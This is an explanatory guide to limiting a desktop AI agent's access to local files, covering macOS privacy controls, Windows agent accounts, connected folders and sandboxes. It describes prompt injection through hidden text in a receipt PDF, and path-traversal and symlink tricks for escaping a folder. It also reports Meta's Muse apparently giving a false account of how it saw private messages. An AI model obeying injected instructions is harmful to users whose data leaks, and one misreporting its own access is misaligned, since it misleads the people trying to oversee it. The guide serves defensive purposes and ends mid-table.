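# How to limit a desktop AI agent's access to local files, including while the laptop is closed

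## What a desktop agent is and how it gets access to files

A desktop agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using the files and programs on a person's computer. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about a document the user pastes in, it can open, edit and save one document after another itself. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies released such agents for ordinary office work, such as sorting a downloads folder or renaming invoices. This work exposes private files to the agent, so the user has to set its scope, meaning which files it may use, which actions it may take, and for how long.

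In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a desktop agent turns 140 receipt files into an expense report every Friday. The job is realistic, since *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the help page for Anthropic's desktop agent, suggests dropping receipts in a folder and asking for a formatted expense report. The agent needs to read 140 files and create one. The laptop holds 12,000 files in Documents, including the receipts, and 200,000 in the home folder, which contains Documents and nearly everything else the user owns on that machine. Access to all of Documents would let the agent reach about 86 times as many files as it needs, and access to the home folder would let it reach more than 1,400 times as many.

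### From a sentence to a changed file

A desktop agent has four parts. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a file by itself. The agent software is the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and enforces limits. A tool is an operation the model can call, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The software runs under an operating-system account, which determines which files the software can access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models "repeatedly calling tools in a loop".

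In the receipts case, the loop starts when the user types "Make this week's expense report from the Receipts folder". The agent software sends that sentence to the model, along with a description of each available tool. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text requesting a list of the folder's contents. The agent software checks the call against its limits, asks the user for consent if the settings require it, and runs the operation. The operating system checks that the account may read the folder and returns 140 file names. The agent software adds those names to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input, and calls the model again. The model then requests the first receipt and extracts the date, the seller and the amount. After it has processed the rest, it returns a call to write a spreadsheet, and the agent software runs that call, which creates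 a new file on the disk. The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no tool call.

The model produces only text, which the agent software turns into operations on the disk. A firm limit therefore has to be set outside the model, in the agent software, the operating system, or a sandbox (a technical barrier that limits which files, programs and network addresses running code can reach). Adding "use only the Receipts folder" to the request makes a stray tool call less likely but doesn't block it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard built from a model might correctly refuse forbidden access 99% of the time, and an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

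A desktop agent has to interpret a request to turn it into commands, and its mistakes do little harm when the task only involves reading files. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes giving the agent a folder of blog drafts and asking which of those "started within the last three months" were unpublished and closest to ready. The agent first used `find`, a standard file-search command, to list text files modified in the past 90 days. This was not quite what he asked, since the search would also match a two-year-old draft with one recent correction. The command returned 46 files. The agent then ran 44 web searches to see which of them Willison had already published, and recommended three drafts. He was pleased with the answer, although one of the three had already appeared elsewhere and he had never meant it for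 the blog.

A desktop agent can reach a document without access to its folder. A connector lets the agent use another app or service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such links. With computer use, the agent operates the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, the agent uses connectors first, the browser when those fall short, and the screen as a last resort. If a user withholds a folder but connects the cloud drive that mirrors it, the agent can still reach nearly all of the same files.

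### Access inherited from the user's account

Operating systems mostly control access to files by user account. Each file has an owner, who can normally read and change it. As The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains for the Mac, apps that run with the user's privileges can therefore open, edit and save the user's files. A word processor could in principle erase every letter saved in the Documents folder, but its developer wrote no code to do so, and people have long relied on developers not to.

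A desktop agent isn't limited to a fixed set of actions. Manus' *Introducing My Computer*, the launch post for the company's desktop app, describes an agent that reads and edits files and controls other applications by typing instructions into the terminal, the computer's window for text commands. A Manus employee used it to build a working Mac program in twenty minutes without writing any code. An agent with a terminal and the user's privileges can do most things the user could do there, including things nobody had in mind when installing it.

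At least on a Mac, some private data is protected by a second check, so an app can't always open every file its user can. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which runs without a sandbox, to try to read the Messages app's database. macOS blocked the attempt because the app lacked Full Disk Access, a permission that gives an app access to nearly all of a user's data, including other apps' data. When Reece then tried to go through Terminal, macOS prompted him to confirm that his app could control it.

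Within the files an agent can reach, the operations differ in what they put at risk:

- Reading leaves the file intact but copies its contents into the model's context. With most assistants that means sending them to the provider's servers. Any text in the file can also influence what the model does next.
- Writing can destroy information without removing a file. If the agent saves this Friday's report over last Friday's, the folder looks complete and the old figures are gone.
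- Deleting causes the most obvious loss, and software can recognise it fairly easily. Anthropic's help page states that Cowork requires explicit permission before it permanently deletes anything.
- Running commands can include all of the above. One line in a terminal can read, overwrite or remove thousands of files, so a general permission to run commands is much wider than it sounds.
- Using the network makes exfiltration possible, that is, sending private data to someone who should not have it. A backup can restore a deleted receipt, but nothing brings back a bank statement from a stranger's server.

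The combination of abilities an agent has matters more than any single ability. An agent that can read private files but can't send anything out is hard to turn into a leak. Manus advertises an agent that can do both as a convenience. A user who is away from home asks for a contract, and the agent finds it on the home computer and emails it to the client through Gmail. An attacker could try to use the same steps to have the file sent to their own address.

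### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The standard way to prevent excessive access is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can harm only what it can reach. For the receipts, an agent with least privilege could read 140 files, create one, and delete none, and it would lose all access once the report is saved.

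Applying the principle requires somebody to know in advance what the job needs, as somebody does for a phone app. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app usually has a fixed purpose, that its developer picks permissions from a set list, and that an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent works out its steps as it goes from a request in ordinary language, so there is no fixed program to inspect, and someone or something has to predict the right permissions from the request.

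Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that a job is finished. The agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in the comment box, but not to touch anything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change. Starting with an empty context is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. Working out new permissions with the old context is risky, because that context now holds text written by strangers. The instructions can also change partway through for good reasons. For example, issue 745 may turn out to depend on another issue that a useful summary also has to cover. Christodorescu and colleagues propose formal languages for writing such permissions and methods for predicting them from a request, but list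 both as open research problems.

This criticism applies most strongly to one-off, loosely worded tasks. The Friday report is an easier case, because the user knows the folder and the output before the agent starts, and both are the same every week. Even so, the agent may sometimes need more than that folder. If a receipt is in euros, it may need to look up an exchange rate on the web, and if a card payment has no matching receipt, it may need to search the user's email. Each addition is sensible for the particular Friday when it comes up. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same conflict more generally, noting that more access tends to make the agent better at the task, while least privilege means giving it less.

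### Mistakes and attacks

An agent can do harm even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), warns that the agent can delete local files if instructed to, and that it may misinterpret what the user wants. For example, a user might add the ambiguous instruction "and clear out the old receipts when you're done", meaning last week's duplicates, and the agent might delete last year's tax records. Precise instructions make such errors less likely, and a backup lets the user restore the deleted files.

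Someone can also cause harm deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent reads to make it serve someone other than its user. For example, a seller could put a line of tiny, pale text in a PDF receipt telling the agent to find bank statements and upload them. The model receives the receipt's text and the user's request in the same context and has no reliable way to determine which has authority. Careful wording by the user helps much less here, because the attacker can write around it and try again. OpenClaw, whose agent runs on its users' own machines, calls prompt injection "an industry-wide unsolved problem", and Willison thought Anthropic could filter attacks on Cowork but could not guarantee that none would get through.

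A narrow scope limits the damage in both cases, so it makes sense to choose the scope first. The general advice can be hard to apply. The early help page for Cowork, which Willison quotes, told users to avoid granting access to sensitive files "like financial documents", but the launch post gave making a list of expenses from screenshots as a typical job, and receipts are financial documents. In practice, a user can give the agent access to the receipts and keep bank statements somewhere else.

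### Local and cloud sessions

In a local session, the agent's work runs on the user's own computer. In a cloud session, it runs on the provider's servers, even if it uses files on the user's computer. When a laptop is closed and goes to sleep, a local session generally stops. A cloud session continues but can't reach the local files. Anthropic, whose Cowork now runs in the cloud, tells users to keep the desktop app open if a task needs those files. Even a local session may send data off the computer, because the model usually runs on the provider's servers. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's new local-first AI runs on your PC* describes an exception, Perplexity's Portable Computer of August 2026, as running the model on the user's hardware and asking before it sends any step to a cloud model. It needs an Nvidia graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, so most laptops can't run it.

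### The products of 2026

The early products of 2026 started on the user's machine. Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January as a research preview for Mac users on its most expensive individual plan, opened it to cheaper and business plans later that month, and brought it to Windows on 10 February. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people direct from chat apps such as WhatsApp, dates from November 2025. According to the blog post *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawd and then Moltbot, and announced the present name on 30 January. By then it had more than 100,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

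OpenAI made an agent for programming before it made one for office work. It released a Mac app for Codex, its coding agent, on 2 February. *Introducing the Codex app* (Willison, 2026) highlights scheduled tasks among the app's features. On 16 April, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), the app gained computer use in the background and the ability to schedule its own future work and wake up to continue it. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general tasks, and merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app that can use local files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reports that more than a million of Codex's five million weekly users were by then using it for something other than software.

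Other companies started with cloud agents and then extended them to the desktop. Manus did so on 16 March, for Mac and Windows. Its agent works in folders the user authorises and asks for consent before each terminal command, unless the user chooses "Always Allow". Perplexity opened a waitlist for its Personal Computer on 11 March and launched it on 16 April, as 9to5Mac (2026) reported. Personal Computer reads and writes in folders the user connects, and can run around the clock on a Mac mini. It sends heavier work to Perplexity's cloud sandbox, according to MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026).

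Google's Gemini app came to the Mac in April, but its agent, Gemini Spark, worked only through a remote browser and a cloud computer until 1 July. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) reported that users could then link local folders in the app's sidebar and revoke that access at any time. Google limited the first release to Ultra subscribers, starting in the United States, according to its *Gemini Spark updates*.

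Meta released a Mac app for its Meta AI assistant on 19 August, and its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, a simulated computer reserved for one user, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can grant read and write access separately and limit a permission to a single task or a period of time, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked for. The launch post mentioned phones and a website, but by the end of September Muse was also running on Macs, in an app that, as Reece noted, has no sandbox.

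## Setting the operating system's file permissions

Muse runs without a sandbox, which isn't unusual. Apple requires one for every app in its Mac App Store, and the ChatGPT and Claude apps for the Mac aren't in the store either. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer John Gruber's explanation that these apps do too many things outside the sandbox to qualify. Some of them add their own limits, but only the limits macOS enforces are independent of the app's maker. The user sets most of these in System Settings, under Privacy & Security.

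### How macOS decides whether an app may open a file

macOS adds a second check to account permissions through a privacy system called TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control). Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* lists Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive, network volumes and removable volumes as places where an app needs the user's consent. Much of the home folder outside those places has no such check. If the user kept the 140 receipts in a new folder directly inside the home folder, an unsandboxed agent, like any other unsandboxed app on the Mac, could read them without a prompt.

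An app can gain access to a protected folder through either intent or consent, the terms used in The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). A user shows intent by picking a file or folder in an Open dialog, which macOS treats as permission without a further prompt. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: How locations are protected* (2026) demonstrates this with a small test app. After the user chose a folder, the app listed its contents and displayed the beginning of a randomly selected text file without triggering the privacy controls.

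macOS checks for the user's consent when an app tries to open a protected file on its own, as agents often do because they choose which files to open. It first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access. If not, it checks whether the user has allowed access to that location, and shows a dialog if the user has never decided. The dialog for Documents covers the whole folder, so a user who clicks Allow to get the expense report done gives the agent access to all 12,000 files.

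Full Disk Access goes much further, opening data that includes Mail, Messages, browsing history and Time Machine backups. According to Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026), which draws on Apple's support document, it also covers photos and the data of other user accounts on the same Mac, and the app can change, delete and export this data as well as read it. An ordinary consent dialog can't grant this permission, so the user has to turn it on in System Settings. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that the makers of desktop agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to do so, because the agent can then take on more kinds of task. Some people run their agents on a separate computer because of this broad access.

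| How the user gives access | What the app can reach | Where to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a file or folder in an Open dialog | That file or folder | Not shown in System Settings |
| Clicks Allow when the app asks for a location | All of that location, such as Documents | Files & Folders |
| Turns on Full Disk Access | Nearly all data on the Mac | Full Disk Access |
| Lets the app control another app | Much of what the other app can reach | Automation, and the device-control settings |

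Agents that run as text commands complicate this because they have no window in which to show a dialog. macOS traces each command back to the app responsible for it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: protected folders* (2026) explains that for most commands typed into Terminal, that app is Terminal. So anyone who gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago to run a backup script has also given it to any agent they start there today. If Terminal has Full Disk Access, clicking OK on the prompt Reece saw about controlling Terminal can also give access to the same data.

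macOS 27, the 2026 version, closed some gaps. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes a change to the private storage areas that macOS keeps for individual apps. Earlier versions asked the user whether one developer's app could open another's area. macOS 27 refuses by default, without a prompt, and leaves the user to change this in Privacy & Security. Apple also moved the user's database of privacy decisions out of reach of apps with Full Disk Access, which could previously have altered it to give themselves more permissions.

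Protection is less consistent for apps that don't use those private areas. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai quotes someone who noticed that Terminal could no longer open the folder where Firefox keeps its user profiles, but could still open the neighboring folder of MacPass, a password manager. The difference came from a fixed list of apps inside macOS, so a user can't assume that macOS guards a folder just because its contents are sensitive.

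### What the permissions don't control

None of these settings controls what the agent does with a file after opening it. An agent with access to Documents can summarise a tax return, send its text to the provider's servers or paste it into an email, and macOS handles the file access the same way in each case. Apple's *Mac User Guide* warns that when a user allows an app to use system configuration files, the app maker's terms and privacy policy govern any information the app collects.

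The privacy permissions also don't separate reading from writing. In *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, Tsai (2026) writes that, as both a user and a developer, he wants a read-only option because he is more comfortable sharing data with an app that can't damage it. He worries less about apps reading his data because he blocks most of them from the network with Little Snitch. That defence is of little use with most desktop agents, which need network access to reach models on the provider's servers.

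Permissions belong to an app, so anyone who takes control of the app may be able to use them. In September 2026 the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle found such a weakness in Muse. According to the reports Tsai collected, another program on the same Mac could change an undocumented setting and redirect the user's dictation to an attacker's server. The attacker could then capture spoken requests and the token that authenticates the user to Meta's servers. Wardle said it was trivial to turn Muse into "the ultimate backdoor". Removing Full Disk Access from Muse wouldn't have fixed the weakness, but it would have limited the files an attacker could reach.

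### The dispute over Muse and Messages

On the Mac, Muse can work with a user's messages, calendar, notes and mail as well as files. In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had used his private messages without permission (Tom's Hardware, *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*). Aten had installed Muse on an iPhone and a Mac mini that he keeps for testing agents, and had asked it to help him find article ideas. He was discussing the iPhone 18 Pro with a podcast co-host in Messages when Muse suggested the subject of their conversation as a good article idea.

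Aten asked how Muse knew about the conversation. Muse replied that the Mac app had seen notification previews and had not read his message history. Aten then found that Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He confirmed that he had not given Muse Full Disk Access, which an app should need to read that database.

Meta denied that Muse could have done this without consent. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the Messages connector is optional and works only if the user turns on both it and Full Disk Access. David Singleton, a Meta executive, added that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections, and called Muse's explanation about notifications inaccurate.

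The technical evidence mostly favours Meta. macOS denied Reece's app access to the same database, and he thinks Aten would have noticed the prompt that appears when an app goes through Terminal. The row number doesn't fit the notification explanation, because previewing new messages wouldn't require working through a database of old ones. It fits an app that had Full Disk Access, perhaps because Aten had turned it on during setup and forgotten, or hadn't understood what he was approving. But a test on one Mac can't establish what the settings were on another, and Reece thought it would be very hard to reconstruct what had gone wrong.

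Both Meta and Reece concluded that Muse had made up its explanation. A model answers a question about its own access by producing plausible text, and it may have no record of what the software around it did. To find out what an agent can read, a user should therefore check the system settings and try a test file instead of asking the agent. Muse has a separate permission system, Sentinel, which Axios says allows actions on the internet or connected services, blocks them, or holds them for the user's approval. But Sentinel is Meta's own software, so it isn't an independent check on Meta.

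### The ChatGPT file-listing complaint

A similar complaint about ChatGPT in July 2026 probably has a simpler explanation. In *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List*, Sohail (2026) reports that a Reddit user updated the Mac app and found some projects missing. When the user asked where they were, ChatGPT gave an exact path to a folder on the Mac. The user concluded that the app, which did not have Full Disk Access, was bypassing macOS and indexing local files, including hidden ones.

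Other Reddit users replied that this was normal. One pointed out that any unsandboxed app, on a Mac or a PC, can find the user's profile folder, where programs usually save their settings. Another explained that the update had replaced the old chat app with one that runs commands on the computer, so ChatGPT could list files as a person could in Terminal. Sohail's article includes no response from OpenAI, but it mentions the app's own risk statement that the app can read and edit files in its workspace and ask for more access when needed.

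The replies are consistent with how macOS works, and nothing in the article suggests that ChatGPT opened a protected folder. Still, the user's surprise was reasonable. OpenAI had turned a chat app into an agent through an update, which would not have triggered a macOS prompt. The unprotected part of the home folder can also hold valuable data, such as the passwords and access keys that programmers' tools often keep in hidden folders there.

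### Apple's response in macOS 27.3

On 2 October, days after the Muse dispute, Apple published a warning to developers that named no company. No Film School's *Here's Why Apple is Issuing a Warning* reprints it in full. Apple wrote that Full Disk Access largely bypasses its privacy controls so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. With communication apps, this could also compromise the privacy of the people users talk to. Apple expected the risk to grow as agents became more capable and autonomous, and promised to require "very explicit user action" to grant such access in future.

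Until then, granting Full Disk Access had been fairly easy. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that when an app tried to read a protected file, macOS would refuse but add the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. The developer then only had to send the user to that screen and ask them to turn the switch on.

Apple introduced the new controls on 16 November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. They cover access to files and control of other apps.

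For some apps, macOS now lets users choose between granting full file access and granting access only to selected protected folders. A user could give a search tool only the folder it searches, for instance. According to Tsai, the default button is Choose Folders. To grant everything, a user has to click Bypass System Protections, a red OK button for each type of data, and Turn On Full Disk Access, then enter a password and click Modify Settings. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes the warning screen, which begins "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from", followed by the app's name. After a user grants full access, a red stop sign stays next to the app in the Files & Folders settings.

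In macOS 27.3, Apple split the permission to control other apps in two. In version 27.2, a single switch called Device Control and Data Access let an app send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). Version 27.3 has an Accessibility setting for assistive technology and a System & App Protection Override setting for automation tools, including agents. With the second setting, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. The user can also choose, for each app, whether the agent must ask every time or may always go ahead, according to Mynavi News. An indicator appears on the screen while one app is controlling another in this way.

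Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that the changes apply only to new requests, so someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September keeps it and will not see the new warning unless they remove the app and add it again. Makers of backup and assistive apps can apply for an exemption that keeps the old procedure for new users.

The final version had not shipped by early December. Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026) dates the third beta to 30 November and gives December as the expected month of public release. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the third beta made the process slightly easier because the "+" button now shows apps that have recently asked for access. It also removed some options that had let testers turn off parts of the new protections.

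#### Objections from developers and testers

Tsai mainly complains that, under the new process, an app can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones the user has granted. Its developer has to write instructions for the user to follow through several screens. Apple tells users to contact the developer if they don't know which folders to choose. Another developer, Kevin Grant, doubted that apps would handle every combination of allowed and refused folders, or that users would understand what they were choosing. He would prefer apps to present the combinations they need in plain terms. That would help less with an agent, because its needs change with each request.

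The developer Wojciech Kulik objects to the warnings, according to ifun.de's *macOS 27.3*. He counted nine clicks to approve a permission that ordinary window-management tools need, and he argues that the warnings confuse what the permission gives an app with what might follow from its misuse. By his account, System & App Protection Override doesn't directly open protected files, allow screen recording or capture what someone types into a protected password field. Apple's support document, quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026), tells users that an app with the unrestricted form can access all their data, see every window and capture every keystroke.

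Kulik's distinction is useful for a tool that only moves windows, but less reassuring for an agent, which could open a message in Mail and read it there without touching Mail's files. His other point, that people learn little from identical warnings for very different apps, also applies to agents. The Eclectic Light Company had already observed in 2025 that people who click through every consent dialog won't catch a malicious app.

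The indicator has annoyed some testers. Help Net Security quotes one who wanted to hide it for apps they had already approved, such as window managers. Viticci is concerned that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access without following the same procedure or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. He has some sympathy with the argument that Apple benefits from discouraging people from giving rival agents the same access.

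Even so, he thinks the new system is better than the old one, and so does Gruber. Experienced users can still grant full access, while people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI can limit those companies' apps to certain folders and might then be more willing to use them. This depends on the companies making agents that work properly with partial access. If an agent keeps failing until the user grants full access, many people will probably click through all the warnings.

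### Microsoft's approach on Windows

On Windows too, an ordinary program has the same access to files as the user who runs it. The privacy settings for Documents and Pictures don't reliably restrict such programs, because Microsoft built those settings mainly for apps in its newer, packaged format. Windows has no close equivalent of the Mac's prompt for access to Documents.

Microsoft's design gives each agent its own account. Microsoft announced it in autumn 2025 and added it to test versions of Windows 11 that November. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop that runs alongside the user's. The agent's account has limited rights, so it doesn't inherit access to the user's private folders. Windows can also distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which is difficult when both use one account.

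Microsoft's documents from the end of 2025 described all this as an experimental preview. It was off by default, only an administrator could turn it on, and the first agent to use it was Microsoft's own Copilot Actions. An agent could request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos. The user could always allow access, have the agent ask every time, or refuse, but the choice applied to all six folders together. To get an expense report from one folder in Documents, a user would have had to give the agent access to the rest of Documents and the five other folders. Windows starts with a stronger separation than macOS, but the preview's consent setting was less precise than the folder choice in macOS 27.3.

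The separate account protects only against agents that use it. Someone who runs another company's agent can get much of the same benefit, without a preview feature, by creating an ordinary second account for that agent.

### Checking what an agent can reach

The user should check what the agent can open now, remove that access, restore it for the receipts folder alone, and confirm that the operating system blocks everything else. To test the agent's access, the user should save a harmless text file containing an invented phrase, such as "copper lantern 58", in Documents but outside the receipts folder.

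#### On a Mac

1. List the access. In System Settings, open Privacy & Security and look for the agent under Files & Folders, Full Disk Access, Automation and Accessibility. Depending on the version of macOS, also check Device Control and Data Access or System & App Protection Override. If the agent runs in Terminal, look for Terminal too.
2. Remove it. Turn off each permission and take the app off the Full Disk Access list, then quit the agent and reopen it. IlSoftware.it's *macOS limita il Full Disk Access* notes that switching from full to limited access in macOS 27.3 also requires removing the app and adding it again.
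3. Grant the receipts folder. Choose it in the agent's own folder picker, and refuse if macOS then asks about the whole of Documents. Don't select Documents in the picker, even briefly.
4. Test it. Ask the agent to open one receipt, which should work. Then give it the exact path of the test file and ask for the phrase. Refuse any prompt that appears.

The third step matters because System Settings doesn't show an app's access to folders that the user has opened through a picker. The Eclectic Light Company showed in April 2026 that an app could read a protected folder while Privacy & Security listed its access as denied. The usual remedy is to run `tccutil reset All` followed by the app's identifier in Terminal, then restart the Mac. This also erases the app's other permissions, and it sometimes fails. A reader's comment under Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*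 reports that the command had no effect and that the only fix was to start the Mac from another disk and delete a hidden marker on the folder.

If the model replies in the fourth step that it isn't allowed to open the file, it may never have tried. The user should check the command's output for an error such as "Operation not permitted", which comes from macOS. The agent's own software may also block the request first, which is good but doesn't test the system's permissions. As a second check, the user can ask the agent to list the files in `~/Library/Messages`, the folder that holds the database in the Muse dispute. Without Full Disk Access, macOS should block that too.

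#### On Windows

1. List the access. Open Task Manager, go to Details and find the user name next to the agent's process. If it is the user's own name, the agent can probably open all of their files. On a PC with Microsoft's preview, also check the agent's file permissions in Settings.
2. Remove it. For an agent in the preview, refuse access to the six folders. For any other agent, uninstall it, create a new standard account without administrator rights and install the agent there. Windows normally keeps one standard account out of another's personal folders.
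3. Grant the receipts folder. In its Properties window, open the Security tab and add the agent's account. Give it read access to the receipts and permission to write only in a separate folder for the finished report.
4. Test it. From the new account, ask the agent to open a receipt by its full path and then the test file. The second request should produce the error "Access is denied".

The Windows version takes longer to set up, but unlike the Mac's privacy settings, it can let the agent read all 140 receipts and save its report without being able to change or delete the receipts. A second account on a Mac can do much the same through ordinary file permissions, provided the agent doesn't also have Full Disk Access, which can extend to other accounts' data.

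## Confining the agent to the folders a task needs

File permissions on a Mac or PC can keep an agent out of Mail or another account's files, but a single consent often covers a folder as large as Documents. Most desktop agents let the user set a narrower limit by choosing a specific folder to open to the agent, called a connected folder. For the Friday expense report, the user could connect only the folder with the 140 receipts instead of all 12,000 files in Documents.

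An agent can reach a file through its file tools, a terminal command, a connector or the screen. A limit on one of these routes may have no effect on another, so the user needs to know what enforces each limit.

### How a chosen folder becomes a limit

The agent gets access to a folder when the user picks it, or when the agent asks for it and the user agrees. The company Pluto Security took apart Claude Cowork's Mac app and traced one such request through the app's logs. The agent called a folder-request tool, the app asked the user about the Desktop, and the user's approval gave the agent access to it for that session. The agent made five of these requests in a single session. Someone answering them from a phone sees the folder's name but little about what the agent plans to do there, so it is better to choose the folder before the task starts.

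The agent software then has to check whether each file the agent requests is inside that folder. Comparing the text of the two paths isn't enough. If the connected folder is `/Users/ana/Documents/Receipts`, a request for `/Users/ana/Documents/Receipts/../Tax/2025.pdf` begins with the right text, but ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to a tax return. A symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, can do the same less visibly. For example, a link called `old` inside Receipts could lead to the Tax folder.

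To prevent this, the software resolves the path by following every link and ".." to the file's real location, then checks whether that location is inside the connected folder. Anthropic describes this check in its guide for companies that restrict which folders employees may connect. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the guide to folder rules in Codex, adds that Codex rejects any rule that uses ".." to reach outside a permitted folder. People who write such rules also have to consider real locations. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells users to permit `/private/tmp` because macOS checks the resolved path.

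This works for file tools because each call names its file. A terminal command may not name the files it uses, since a script can build a file's path as it runs. Agent software therefore often runs commands in an environment where the other files are unavailable. In the session that Pluto Security traced, Cowork mounted the approved folder inside a virtual machine on the user's Mac, making the folder available at a new location. Commands inside the virtual machine had no path to folders that the app hadn't mounted.

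Cowork now runs most tasks in the cloud, where commands can't access the user's disk directly. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that requests for local files go through the desktop app, which checks each one against the connected folders.

### Read-only and read-write access

A connected folder can be read-only or open to both reading and writing. OpenAI's Codex has three access levels, `read`, `write` and `deny`. With `read`, commands can list a folder and open its files but can't create, change, rename or delete anything. `write` allows all of these actions, and `deny` allows none. A rule for a specific folder overrides a rule for the folder that contains it, so a user can deny access to Documents and then allow access to one folder inside it.

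Codex has no access level that allows adding new files without changing old ones. An agent that can save this Friday's report in a folder can also overwrite or delete last Friday's. The output folder should therefore contain only the current report, and the user can move finished reports elsewhere.

Claude Desktop has a similar read-only setting, which Anthropic documents for administrators. According to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, users of the ordinary version can connect any folder their own account can open. No administrator's limit will stop someone who selects the whole home folder by mistake.

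Read-only access protects files from damage but doesn't keep them private. In *Running a Bot on Your Computer*, Oliveira describes an expenses file stored in Downloads next to a bank statement and a tax return. If the user gives the bot read-only access to Downloads, it can still open the wrong file and copy its contents into the model's context. Oliveira suggests copying the expenses file into a new folder and giving the bot access to that folder instead.

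### Comparing the barriers

Permission checks in the agent software require almost nothing extra from the user, because they come with the product. They stop ordinary mistakes, such as a file tool opening a document in the wrong folder. But they often run inside the same program that handles text from strangers. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforced file access with the same privileges they used to process input, so an attacker who took over that program could also switch off the check. By then, OpenClaw had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

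An operating-system sandbox enforces limits from outside the agent's program. The agent's software gives the operating system a list of permitted locations, and the system applies it to each command and every program the command starts. The limit still applies if the model is tricked into running a harmful script. macOS includes a sandbox called Seatbelt, and agents on Linux commonly use one called bubblewrap. On a Mac, one command turns on the built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that sandbox covers only terminal commands. Anthropic also offers a separate program, still a research preview, that puts the whole agent inside the same kind of sandbox.

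A container holds a program and its own set of files, and the user chooses which of the computer's folders to add. It can hold the entire agent, including its file tools and connectors. But the developer the-gigi (2026) points out that containers share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let a program escape the container. Containers also need software such as Docker, which suits programmers better than most office workers.

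A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for an agent to escape. Pluto Security found that Cowork's virtual machine used a 10 GB disk image, 4 GB of memory and four processor cores. The main service inside it ran with full administrator rights and several protections switched off, so the agent's isolation depended almost entirely on the virtual machine itself. Anthropic warns companies that their security software can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine.

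Smaller virtual machines, called microVMs, start faster and use less memory, and the-gigi describes them as close to containers on both. Docker offers them for coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, and advertises "no path back to the host". That claim describes the barrier around the virtual machine, but a folder the user shares with the agent is still a way in and out. If the user shares it read-write, the agent can damage the real files.

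A separate user account limits file tools, commands and connectors together, as long as they all run under it. The user has to sign in twice and share or copy files between accounts. Codex can do part of this itself on Windows, where its stronger sandbox can run commands under dedicated accounts with few privileges.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks in the app | File tools opening files outside the folder | Commands, and attacks on the agent software | Almost none |
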